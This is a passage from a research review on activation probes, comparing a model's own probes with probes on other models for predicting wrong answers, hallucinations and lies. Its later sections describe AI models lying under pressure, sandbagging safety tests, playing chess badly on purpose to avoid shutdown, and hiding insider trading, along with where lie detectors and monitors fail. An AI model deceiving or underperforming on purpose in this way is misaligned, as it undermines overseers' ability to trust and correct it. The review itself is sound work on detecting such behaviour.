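| **Disagreements** | Llama | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 | +0.012 |
| **Disagreements** | Qwen | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 | −0.060 |

On the disagreements, all nine factual differences are positive and statistically significant. No self-probe has a significant advantage in mathematics. Replacing the linear probes with small neural networks gave similar results.

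Ashuach and colleagues summarise the factual advantage as about 5%, which is easy to misread as five points of AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe closes:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{self}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{reader}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{reader}}}$$

For Gemma on TriviaQA, a difference of 0.034 closes 6.8% of that distance. The average difference over the nine factual comparisons is only 0.022.

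The formula also gives the scores themselves, because the difference divided by the share equals 1 minus the reader probe's score. For Gemma on TriviaQA this is 0.034/0.068, or 0.50, so the best reader probe scored about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53. Over the nine factual comparisons, the best reader probes scored between about 0.48 and 0.56, and the self-probes between about 0.50 and 0.57. The self-probes scored about 0.74 to 0.80 on the full test, so most of their apparent ability to predict the target's success disappears on questions where another model's result differs.

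Averaging over layers hides some of the signal. Using the best layer instead raised the factual differences to between 0.030 and 0.081, but the self-probes still reached only about 0.53 to 0.59.

### Whose private information?

A self-probe can beat a reader probe on disagreements even if the target has no private information. Ashuach and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, so what follows is an inference from their design and numbers.

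Suppose Gemma's activations carry a private signal of whether Gemma has recalled the answer, and Llama's activations carry no such signal about Llama. A reader probe trained on Gemma's activations to predict Llama's success will learn to use Gemma's signal, which is misleading on questions where the two models disagree. Llama's self-probe can use only public features, but it scores higher because it doesn't pick up Gemma's signal.

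If this account is right, the reader should outperform the self-probe on the full test, where the reader's extra signal helps, and do worse on the disagreements. Qwen's results follow that pattern on all three factual datasets. Gemma's fit less well, since its self-probe did better on both tests. That may be because Gemma encodes the public features best.

The factual datasets provide some evidence that the self-probes carry information specific to their targets, beyond difficulty shared between models. Two models have opposite labels on a disagreement subset, so if a difficulty score ranks the questions in the same order for both, its two AUROCs average 0.5. A score that gets 0.6 for one model, for example, gets 0.4 for the other. The MATH results roughly fit this pattern, with self-probes at about 0.66 for Gemma and 0.38 for Llama. On the factual datasets, however, the nine self-probes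 average about 0.54. This comparison is rough, because the published figures may not weight every pair of models equally.

A self-probe's advantage over a reader probe need not come from private information, because the self-probe can also learn which topics its target is strong in. A reader probe could learn this too, but its own model's recall signal would still hurt its accuracy on questions where the two models disagree.

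The embedding model avoids this problem because it doesn't answer questions, and the self-probes beat it in the factual comparisons as well. This is the study's best evidence that the target has private information. The embedding model may miss some public features, but the self-probes beat it only slightly on the full factual tests, so missing those features cannot hurt its predictions much.

A harder problem is that an embedding model gives no answers, so it cannot disagree with the target. Ashuach and colleagues do not specify which questions they used to score the embedding model on "disagreements". The comparison is good if they used questions on which the target disagreed with another language model.

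In their appendix, Ashuach and colleagues address a different objection. Disagreements tend to occur on harder questions, near the limit of what a model knows, and such questions might favour self-probes for some general reason. They reply that extra difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe about equally, whereas the reader probes lost more. But a misleading signal in the reader would produce the same unequal loss, so this reply doesn't settle which model's private information explains it. The difference is also small. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the self-probe fell from about 0.75 to 0.53, and the best reader probe fell from about 0.73 to 0.50.

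A cleaner test would separate the questions that the reader answered correctly from those it got wrong. Within each group, researchers could compare how well the two probes distinguish the target's right answers from its wrong ones. The reader's signal about its own success would then no longer be systematically misleading. Ashuach and colleagues have the data for this comparison but do not report the results.

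### Layers, mathematics and a larger model

On disagreements, the factual self-advantage is near zero or slightly negative in the early layers, becomes reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15, and grows towards the end of the network. Ashuach and colleagues connect this with memory retrieval, since a model has to process a question before it can recall anything about it. But the reader's signal would produce much the same pattern, because a reader also retrieves facts in its middle and later layers, so the penalty on its probe should grow there too.

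For mathematics, the team found no consistent advantage at any depth. They suggest that a problem's structure determines how hard it is, and that any competent model can detect this structure. The evidence is much better for MATH, where each pair of models disagrees on 2,519 to 2,967 problems, than for GSM1K, where each pair disagrees on only 142 to 216. Even if the target got exactly half of 142 problems right, a probe that guessed would often score anywhere from about 0.40 to 0.60, so a self-advantage of 0.02, like the one for factual questions, would be too small to detect.

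The timing of the probe may also matter. A model can recall a name almost at once, but it may need hundreds of tokens to solve a mathematics problem. At the end of the question, its activations may contain little information about whether its solution will be correct, so the result doesn't show whether private information appears once the model starts solving the problem.

Ashuach and colleagues also repeated the study with a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as both a target and an additional reader. It was never the best reader on the factual datasets. The nine differences in the table stayed the same, but two of them, both on Mintaka, were no longer significant in the new analysis. The GSM1K differences on disagreements changed substantially, from −0.035, +0.012 and −0.060 to −0.133, −0.090 and −0.173, which is another reason not to rely on that dataset.

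When Qwen-3-32B was the target, its self-probe had no advantage on any full test. On the disagreements, the self-probe matched the best reader on Mintaka and beat it by 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA. In the best layer, only the HotpotQA advantage (0.045) was significant.

### What the probes respond to

Much of a self-probe's score on the full test seems to depend on who or what the question is about. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, in a sentence of the form "This text discusses A, B, and C", and trained new probes on the target's activations for that sentence. These probes kept 75% of the original score's margin above chance (0.5) on TriviaQA, 74% on HotpotQA and 54% on Mintaka. They kept 76% on MATH, probably because words such as "eigenvalue" reveal the topic and so the likely difficulty. On GSM1K the score fell to chance, because knowing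 that a question mentions a savings account is little help in predicting how hard the sum is.

The team ran this experiment only on each target's own activations, so familiarity with a name could still be partly private to the target. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, give a better idea of how much is public. Their target was Llama 3 8B, and their reader was sBERT, an embedding model with 22.7 million parameters. Such a small model can store few facts, so they treat its score as an estimate of what the question alone reveals. They subtract that estimate from the self-probe's score and call the remainder self-awareness.

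Seo and colleagues describe several ways a question can reveal whether the model's answer will be marked correct. On Mintaka, Llama got 73% of yes/no questions right but only 40% of questions with a numerical answer. ParaRel, a set of factual prompts, lists a single correct field for each person, although some people worked in several. An answer of "mathematics" for Daniel Bernoulli is marked wrong because the key lists "physics", and a probe can learn that answers about a person's field are often marked wrong. To reduce these shortcuts, the team removed some types of question and tested probes on topics absent from training.

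| Dataset | sBERT reader probe | Self-probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka, fewer question types and new topics | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |

(For the original Mintaka, the paper gives a difference of 0.085, which does not match its own scores.)

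On the original ParaRel, a tiny model with no access to Llama scored within about six points of the self-probe. Both scores were lower on the refined datasets, but the gap was wider, which Seo and colleagues interpret as greater use of information about the model.

These gaps probably overstate the private information because sBERT is a weak reader. On the original Mintaka, it trails the self-probe by 0.104. Ashuach and colleagues used the same dataset with a slightly later Llama of the same size, and their best reader trailed by only 0.002. The two studies used different probes, but the contrast suggests that sBERT misses a lot of public information that a larger model encodes.

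Some of the model-specific information may be ordinary confidence. Seo and colleagues told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On new ParaRel topics, this average had an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.703 for the probe on the activations.

Another possibility is that these probes detect recall. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that probes for correct answers mostly detect whether the model is drawing on stored associations with the subject, whether or not these lead to a true answer. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 prompts to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from carrying information from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed.

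They called an error an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for right answers. An example is "Chicago", a city that often appears alongside Obama in training text. They called the other errors unassociated hallucinations, which were mostly about lesser-known subjects. Llama produced 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

A probe on Llama's last-token activations separated unassociated hallucinations from right answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but the AUROC for associated hallucinations was only 0.69. For Mistral, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63. After being fine-tuned to refuse using examples of one kind of error, Llama refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, but only 33% of those that had led to associated ones.

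Cheang and colleagues tested whether the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page could predict right and wrong answers, but they did not test a second language model. For Llama, page views separated unassociated hallucinations from right answers with an AUROC of 0.87, not far below the probe's 0.93. The subject's fame therefore largely predicts recall, even though recall happens inside a particular model. On associated hallucinations, page views did no better than guessing, at 0.48, so the probe's 0.69 reflects something other than popularity. It might still be detectable from another language model's activations, for example if that model's training text also linked Obama with Chicago.

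The weak result on associated hallucinations means that the probe fails to track truth, but it may still track belief. If Llama believes that Obama was born in Chicago, a belief probe should treat that answer like a right one. The useful comparison would be with a reader model that answers "Honolulu", because the two models would then hold different beliefs about the same question.

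## Detecting false statements in another model's text

Researchers also train probes to flag hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in text that a model has already written. A second model can process the same text, so the reader control tests whether the activations of the model that wrote it, the generator, carry extra information. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) argued that they should, because a probe on the generator has access to features that "would not be directly and efficiently available" to a second model that sees only the text.

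In one study, Llama 2 13B wrote news summaries, chat replies based on a given sentence, and restaurant descriptions based on a list of facts. Annotators marked every phrase that the source did not support. The team scored detectors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both catching hallucinations and avoiding false alarms. Their best probes reached 0.75, 0.94 and 0.90 on the three tasks, while ChatGPT, prompted to judge the same responses, reached 0.63, 0.74 and 0.74. But the probes were trained on hundreds or thousands of annotated examples from the same tasks, and most of the text-based detectors were not. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of using the generator's activations from the benefit of training.

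In a better comparison from the same paper, CH-Wang and colleagues ran the 13B model's responses through Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B, trained new probes on those models' activations, and found no statistically significant difference in detection. This reader control does not support their claim about the generator, but it is not strong evidence that the probes perform equally well either. The readers belong to the same family as the generator, and one of the three test sets had fewer than 200 responses, so the comparison could have missed a moderate advantage from using the generator's own activations.

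They also made artificial hallucinations by editing either a human-written text or the source it was based on. Llama had written none of these statements, so its activations could not reflect having made them up. Probes trained and tested on this material still had F1 scores of 0.86, 0.95 and 0.99, but probes trained on it scored only 0.66, 0.83 and 0.71 on Llama's own hallucinations. Llama's own errors may come with an internal signal that the edited texts lack, or they may be different kinds of error.

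### What a source document changes

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of hallucination benchmarks, treats hallucination as a property of the input, the output and the available evidence rather than of the model. Whether a statement counts as a hallucination can depend heavily on that evidence. In an example from CH-Wang and colleagues, a summary of a novel adds that the Nubian goat is a British breed, which is true but counts as a hallucination because the novel does not mention it.

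When a benchmark supplies a source document, the reader model has everything the annotators had and only needs to compare the two texts. Without a source, the label depends on facts about the world, so the reader model has to know them or judge how plausible the statement is. In both cases the text determines the label, so the self-probe and reader probe should tie, and there is no disagreement subset to examine further.

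A generator could still have an advantage on claims that the reader cannot check, because its activations might show whether it recalled a name or invented one. This advantage should be largest for obscure facts with no source document and smallest where the reader can look up the answer in the text, as it can in most of the studies with readers.

### Tests that include the generator's own detector

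Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) report the most useful test without source documents in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They asked five models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, for long, detailed answers about scientific topics, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for the names, dates and citations in each answer and marked them as supported or not. The researchers trained a detector on each model using that model's own answers, and tested every detector on the answers of all five. Detectors tested on another model's text typically had an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of that of detectors tested on their own model's text.

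Their procedure differs from the template in two ways. First, the team did not retrain the detectors for the other model's text, so the readers were never trained on the target's labels. This handicaps the readers and may explain part of the small gap. Second, the detectors combined linear probes with adapters, small sets of extra weights trained inside the model's layers, which change the activations that the probe receives. A reader with adapters can learn to compute something that its original activations did not make available. For the two Llama models in the study, adapters raised the AUROC on such answers from about 0.85 and 0.87 to 0.89 and 0.90.

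Obeso and colleagues also trained a detector on Mistral Small 24B using answers that Llama 3.1 8B had written. It did about as well as a detector trained on Mistral's own answers, with AUROCs within 0.02 of each other. Mistral had written none of the training text, so the detector could not have learned a signal that arises only when Mistral invents something. A self-probe of this sort therefore seems to rely mostly on signals that also arise when the model reads text it did not write.

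Detectors built on larger models did better on every model's answers, so a small model's own detector was not the best at finding that model's mistakes. Larger models also received more adapter weights, which may partly explain their detectors' better results. If the advantage comes from knowledge, a detector on a larger model may flag a wrong date because the larger model learned the right one, even though the small model believed what it wrote.

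Mistakes in the labels also make the detectors look more alike. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude's annotation caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged names and dates. If such mistakes are unrelated to the detectors' scores, they move every AUROC towards 0.5 and shrink the gaps between detectors. The real difference between a generator's detector and a reader's may therefore be somewhat larger than the measured 0.02 to 0.04.

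Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, ran a related test with probes trained on short benchmark questions. They had models write texts on 500 subjects, including people, places and films. They then split the texts into single claims and passed these through a different model with its own probes. They take the results to suggest that a detector need not share the generator's architecture. But the generators' own probes did only modestly well on these claims, and some were close to chance in some domains, so another model's probes could match them without being very accurate.

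Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, make a stronger claim, that hallucinations can be easier to detect from the activations of a model reading the text than from those of the model that generated it. They tried to find the exact token at which each hallucination begins. In their main test, Mistral 7B had answered questions from source passages, and the reader was the smaller SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained the same five kinds of classifier on each model's activations, with the same labels, as the reader control requires. Their score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what fraction of flagged tokens are correct as the detector catches more of the real ones. This measure suits rare events, and guessing would score about 0.005 here.

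| Classifier | Mistral's own activations | SmolLM2's activations |
|---|---|---|
| **Small neural network, one token at a time** | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| **Sequence network** | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| **Sequence network with label-order rules** | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| **The same, with attention** | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| **BERT with label-order rules** | 0.043 | 0.079 |

(The label-order rules prevent a classifier from marking the middle of a hallucination without first marking its beginning.)

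The best reader score is 0.021 higher than the best self-score. The test set contained only 57 tokens at which a hallucination began, and the experiment used one pair of models and one random seed, as Gupta and Buscaldi acknowledge. Another of their checks, on a different dataset with 265 such tokens, gives an idea of the noise. When they replaced their carefully chosen layers with randomly selected ones, the small network's score rose from 0.330 to 0.380. This change should not have helped, but the increase was more than twice the reader's 0.021 lead.

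The result also depends on the classifier. The small network, which is the closest to an ordinary probe, does better with Mistral's own activations. SmolLM2 does better only with classifiers that impose label-order rules, and these classifiers partly interpret the sequence themselves. The safest reading is that a much smaller model can come close to the generator on text with a source, and that the data don't show which is better.

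Gupta and Buscaldi found a larger lead when Google's Gemma 2 2B read text by SmolLM2. Gemma scored 0.471, while the best detector on SmolLM2's own activations scored 0.380. Gemma was the more capable model, and the questions followed the design of PsiloQA, a benchmark that, according to Belikova and Rykov, leaves out the passage needed for the answer. Without that passage, a reader that has learned more facts has an advantage.

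### Tests with readers only

Two other studies used far more labelled text, but neither trained a matching probe on the models that wrote it. Both used RAGTruth, a collection of almost 18,000 responses that six models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2) wrote from source documents. Human annotators marked every unsupported phrase.

In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained linear probes on four models, Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, none of which had written any of the text they read. Each model processed the source, the question and the finished response, and the probe used the model's middle-layer activations, averaged over the response. The AUROCs ranged from 0.879 for the smallest model (3 billion parameters) to 0.894 for the largest (14 billion).

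These scores show that a reader can detect the hallucinations well, but not what the generators' own activations would have added. Self-probes were possible for four of the generators, but not for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, because OpenAI does not release their weights. The nearest substitute is ReDeEP, a method that analyses the generator's internal workings. Its published score on responses by Llama 2 13B is 0.824, compared with 0.916 for the probe on the largest reader. The comparison is unfair, as Rathmayr and colleagues point out about a similar one, because their detector was trained on RAGTruth's human labels and ReDeEP was not.

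Other checks give more evidence about how public the label is. Removing one generator's responses from the training data lowered the probe's score on that generator by at most about 0.02, so the probe isn't detecting a habit of one particular writer. Recognising the writer does raise the overall AUROC, because GPT-4 hallucinated in 9% of its responses and Mistral in 56%. The best reader's probe had an average AUROC of 0.857 within single generators, compared with 0.894 overall. Response length alone had an AUROC of 0.664, but the probe still scored 0.881 among responses of similar length.

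Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each reader whether the response contained anything the source did not support, and used the probability it gave to "Yes" as its score. These scores had AUROCs between 0.418 and 0.728, and every reader's probe beat its own answer by at least 0.166. They used only one wording, so a better prompt might narrow the gap. If a self-probe beat such answers, that would not be evidence of private information, as with the prompted judge in the study by Nikankin and colleagues. LettuceDetect, a much smaller text classifier that its developers had fine-tuned on RAGTruth, reached an AUROC of 0.864, so training on the labels seems to matter more than whose activations the detector uses.

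A self-probe might still outperform the readers' probes before the response is written. Once the response exists, any reader can check it against the source, but at the last token before it, the readers' probes scored about 0.52, barely above chance. RAGTruth gives the same prompt to all six generators, and one may hallucinate where another does not, so the label at that point depends on which model is responding. The generator's own activations might already contain some sign of whether it will hallucinate.

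*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) tested seven reader models ranging from Qwen2.5 0.5B to Gemma 2 9B, an eighteen-fold difference in size. The readers' best AUROCs on RAGTruth all fell between 0.814 and 0.837. The smallest reader scored 0.825, so predicting the hallucination labels seems to require little model ability.

The readers may agree partly because all seven detectors also received three inputs that are the same, or nearly the same, whichever model is the reader: the score of a separate hallucination classifier, the length of the answer relative to the source, and the number of words the two had in common. However, when Singh, Paudel and Roy examined which inputs mattered in one part of their detector, measures of the reader's attention accounted for over 88% of the importance, especially how much it attended to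 the source while processing the answer. That is what one would expect of a detector that compares two texts. The study contains no self-probe. Its lead over the generator-based ReDeEP comes from a comparison with ReDeEP's published scores, and has the same problem of unequal training.

Belikova and Rykov warn that replacing the generator's activations with a reader's changes the signal, and that researchers should report the substitution. A detector based on the probabilities that the generator gave to its own words generally can't use a reader instead, because the reader's probabilities would measure how predictable the text is for the reader, not the generator.

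### When the answer gives itself away

A detector may not need any model's activations. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small language models to write the conclusions of logical arguments and tried to predict which conclusions were correct. One predictor was a probe on the activations of the model that wrote the answer. The other used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, its format and whether it looked complete.

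At first, an answer counted as correct if it shared enough keywords with the expected conclusion. On arguments with an unfamiliar structure, the visible features had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. Two leading language models then judged the answers, which cut the share counted as correct from 15.7% to 5.5%. With these better labels, the visible features far outperformed the probe on a 4-billion-parameter model, with an AUROC of 0.947 against 0.818. Under a more lenient standard for correctness, the scores were 0.970 and 0.837. Adding the probe to the visible features did not help. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so their errors were easy to see in the text.

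The probe scored lower than a classifier given a visible feature of the text, so its success was no evidence of hidden knowledge. The activations may still have contained the information. The classifier received it as one clean number, while the probe had to find it among thousands of activations with limited training data.

Keyword labels can also make a probe appear to find an internal signal of correctness where there is none. Suppose the right conclusion is "the bridge is closed and the ferry is running". One model writes only "the bridge", and the keyword rule marks it wrong. Another repeats all the premises and concludes that the ferry is not running, but the rule marks it right because it used every keyword. Over many answers, the "correct" label roughly tracks length and repetition. The model's activations reflect how much it has written and which words it has used, so a probe can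 learn to predict the labels from that.

Researchers usually test for such a shortcut by trying the probe on new topics or new kinds of argument. This test fails here because long answers contain more keywords on the new topics too. Villuri and colleagues found that the false signal persisted in such tests. A researcher could therefore reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the probe had found a general representation of correctness.

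Many hallucination studies have labelled answers as correct or incorrect using ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored too low to count as correct, whether or not they were true. It also reports strong correlations between answer length and the scores of several established detectors. Srey and colleagues compared three ways of labelling answers to trivia and science questions, and found that probes trained on a language model's verdicts did better than those trained on ROUGE labels.

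If a self-probe relies on the length and wording of an answer, a reader probe should do about as well, because another model's activations also reflect those features. That tie would expose a false claim of privileged access, but it would not show that the two models share a representation of truth, since both probes may rely on length. Obeso and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of "model-agnostic features of factuality". Their web-based labels avoid the keyword problem, but a detector could still rely on regularities such as models inventing citations more often than countries. A baseline that used only the type and length of each name or citation would show how much of the agreement comes from such regularities.

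To avoid this problem, Villuri and colleagues removed the written answer. They gave Qwen3 0.6B a set of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, yes or no. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, but the model said "yes" every time, so its answers contained no information about validity. A probe on its activations still separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964, even for arguments whose structure was absent from the training data. Without any probe, the strength of the model's preference for "yes" over "no" separated them with an AUROC of 0.887. Most of the information had therefore reached the output, but the model's overall preference for "yes" was so strong that it never answered "no".

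A probe on the activations of another model, Phi-3.5, scored 0.990 on the same conclusions. The 0.964 is therefore not evidence that Qwen has special access to the label, although Qwen's activations clearly hold information that its answers do not.

Even this test did not measure logic alone. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe on Qwen's activations still had an AUROC of 0.817, because many invalid conclusions sounded implausible by themselves. The exception was a small set of invalid conclusions that used the same words as the valid version but swapped the roles of people or things. On those, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

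## Lie detectors compared with readers outside the lying model

Researchers on language models usually define a lie as a statement that the model itself believes to be false. Two models can therefore give the same false answer when only one is lying, so a second model ought to be an especially useful control for lie detectors. But most of the lies that researchers have collected concern well-known facts or information in the prompt, which another model can check. Researchers have also mostly compared their detectors with a language model prompted to judge the transcript. Few have trained a probe on a second model's activations, and those who did were usually studying something else.

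### The Apollo probe and its text judge

The best-known deception probe comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B with two sets of examples. One set contained responses to simple role-playing scenarios, and the other contained pairs that differed only in whether the system prompt told the model to be honest or deceptive.

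In each pair, the prompt was followed by a factual statement with its last five words removed, and the probe learned from the last five remaining tokens. If the statement were "The city of Istanbul is the largest city in Turkey", the model would process only "The city of Istanbul is", which is not yet true or false. The probe therefore learns to tell the two instructions apart, and any model that reads the prompt has access to that difference.

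The team then tested the probes on responses Llama wrote in more realistic situations, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test (sandbagging). AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a cut-off meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did about as well as the probe when the team gave it the transcripts and asked whether Llama had responded deceptively. The team had put more work into improving the probe than into improving this judge. They also noticed that the probe gave much lower scores to chat unrelated to deception. They suggested that, whether or not a response is deceptive, the probe may partly detect that the text is about deception, which a reader outside the model can also see.

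Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in how Apollo's released code set the cut-off. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, so the cut-off should be the average that only 1% of ordinary responses exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all ordinary responses and used the score that only 1% of those tokens exceeded. With the corrected cut-off, the catch rate on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original cut-off was therefore too low and must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses. The correction doesn't change the AUROCs.

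### What a text judge can establish

A text judge and a reader probe both use a second model, but they test different things. The judge is prompted with a transcript and a question about it, usually without labelled examples. Experimenters see only its answer, so it tests what a prompted model can infer from the text. A reader probe is a linear classifier trained on the second model's activations with labelled examples. It can use any information such a classifier can find there, including information that would not appear in the model's answer to a prompt.

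A prompted judge can do much worse than a reader probe. In Nikankin and colleagues' study of mathematical reasoning, a prompted judge did badly even though reader probes matched the self-probes. When a judge matches a self-probe, as GPT-4o did, the text alone is evidently enough to reach that score. The text may also be enough when a judge does worse, because a reader probe might still have matched the self-probe.

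The result also depends on what the judge is given to read. Cooney and colleagues removed the system prompt from the transcripts they gave their judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, to hide any instruction to lie, but they kept the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. The system prompt will usually still affect the lying model's activations, so a probe on those activations may outperform the judge only because it has access to information from the prompt that the judge lacks.

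In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim compared a monitor that reads only the transcript with one that also receives a probe's score for each token. Existing probes produced "weak but encouraging" improvements, which means they supplied something the monitor had not picked up from the text. To show that this was information private to the lying model, researchers would also have to give the monitor scores from a probe on a different model and find that these helped less.

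*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, is the most widely used collection of lies for such comparisons. It includes lies that models were prompted to tell and lies they were trained to tell. Cooney and colleagues report that the Apollo probe performed close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings. So did an older detector that asks the model unrelated yes/no questions after a suspected lie and looks for a pattern in the answers.

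The benchmark's developers labeled lies by first asking each model the same question several times without any pressure to lie. If the model answered consistently, a later statement that contradicted those answers counted as a lie. The label therefore depends on the model, which is necessary for a control with a second model. But this method also includes lies that no one would need a probe to detect. In one example, the model explains that Ankara is in Turkey, says it will now give a deceptive answer, and then says Ankara is in Luxembourg.

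### A judge that uses its own knowledge

Nineteen teams took part in Aletheia's Quest, a July 2026 competition that compared text judges with detectors that had access to the suspect model's activations. It used the definition of lying from *Liars' Bench*. The suspects were models from three families (Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super) with 27 to 120 billion parameters, and versions of them fine-tuned to lie in different styles. In the "black-box" track, detectors could read the conversation, talk to the suspect and use a smaller judge, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the "white-box" track, they could also use the suspect's internals.

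EleutherAI, a research group that led both tracks for most of the month, published a detailed account. These are AUROCs on the two validation datasets, averaged over the three model families:

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| **Organisers' text judge** | 0.961 | 0.556 |
| **Organisers' best activation probe** | 0.746 | 0.543 |
| **EleutherAI, text only** | 0.966 | 0.885 |
| **EleutherAI, with internals** | 0.987 | 0.903 |

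On Iris, a simple text judge was nearly perfect. On Notus it was close to chance, and EleutherAI improved it greatly by splitting the task into steps. The judge first answered the user's question with the suspect's reply hidden. It then rewrote the suspect's reply as a list of plain factual claims. Finally, it decided twice whether the reply was honest or deceptive, with the order of the two options reversed the second time.

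Access to the suspect's internals raised the overall average from 0.926 to 0.945. The team mostly used this access to question the suspect. They showed it its own conversation, presented as someone else's, asked whether the final reply had been accurate and honest, and measured how strongly it preferred "no" to "yes". They used a linear probe only for transcripts that involved tools and contained no factual claim the judge could check. The suspects were three to thirteen times larger than the judge, so the gain may have come from using a better reader. Putting a different large model in the suspect's place would have tested this.

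EleutherAI also ran an experiment that shows how a reader can succeed when the wording of a reply gives no clue that it is a lie. They asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions, five times each, and kept 60 that it always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They then attached the reply "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one" to all 120. Whether the reply is a lie depends only on whether Gemma knows the answer, so it is a lie for the first 60 questions and true for the others.

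Three judges from different model families still separated the lies from the honest replies, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. This seems to be because models know much the same things, so a judge could in effect use its own knowledge as a stand-in for the suspect's. Whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer a question correctly predicted whether Gemma could, with an AUROC of about 0.82. When one of the two models did not know an answer, the other did not know it either about 96% of the time, compared with about 23% of the time overall.

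The team then grouped questions on which Qwen's own knowledge was the same. Within those groups, they could no longer distinguish the judges' success from chance. Ashuach and colleagues' study of right and wrong answers did not include this kind of comparison. If a probe on Gemma still separated lies from honest replies within these groups, that would be good evidence of private information. With only 120 questions, though, the comparison could miss a modest advantage for either kind of detector.

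The judges performed at chance when the suspect model's denials were about itself and had no factual answer the judges could look up. A judge can use its own knowledge of geography in place of the suspect's, but it has no comparable knowledge of what another developer trained the suspect to do.

### Detectors trained on the liar's own lies

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried to give a detector every advantage that could come from being part of the lying model. They collected about 200,000 labelled responses from eight families of open-weight models in 12 kinds of situation. Each model first stated a belief in a neutral setting. The experimenters then put it under pressure, for example by making it a company spokesman or by threatening to shut it down if it played chess too well. They treated responses that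 contradicted the stated belief as candidate lies, which GPT-5 reviewed with access to the correct answers.

They then fine-tuned models from the Gemma 3 family to detect lies in their own transcripts. This is a more powerful detector than a linear probe, because fine-tuning can change how the model processes the text. The average AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than prompting the model without fine-tuning. Larger models, with prompting alone, often did better than the fine-tuned detectors. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters scored 0.98 to 0.99, although this was on its own lies, which may have been easier to detect than Gemma's.

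The detectors transferred between kinds of lie mostly through superficial similarities. A detector trained on cases where the model denied being able to read pictures made of text characters also worked on cases where the model played chess badly on purpose, since both involve claiming to be unable to do something. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned the surface form of each situation.

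If so, another model fine-tuned on the same transcripts should do about as well on both familiar and new lies. Testing this would complete the control. Prompting a larger model is a weaker substitute because it changes both the size of the reader and the detection method.

The study also found that models of every size were better at judging whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than whether they themselves had. This weakens the case that a model has special access to its own lies, because the third-person question treats the model as an outside reader of its own transcript. But differences between the prompts may partly explain the gap. In their simplest versions, the third-person prompt let the model write out its reasoning and give a score from 1 to 100, while the first-person prompt required a single letter. A model playing a character may also avoid admitting a lie to stay in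 character.

GPT-5 reviewed the labels using written transcripts and information about each task, and changed about a quarter of them. Labels made this way favour lies that a text reader can recognise, so they may also overstate the accuracy of text judges. Hopkins and colleagues find it hard to trust even their best labels.

### Other models reading the same lies

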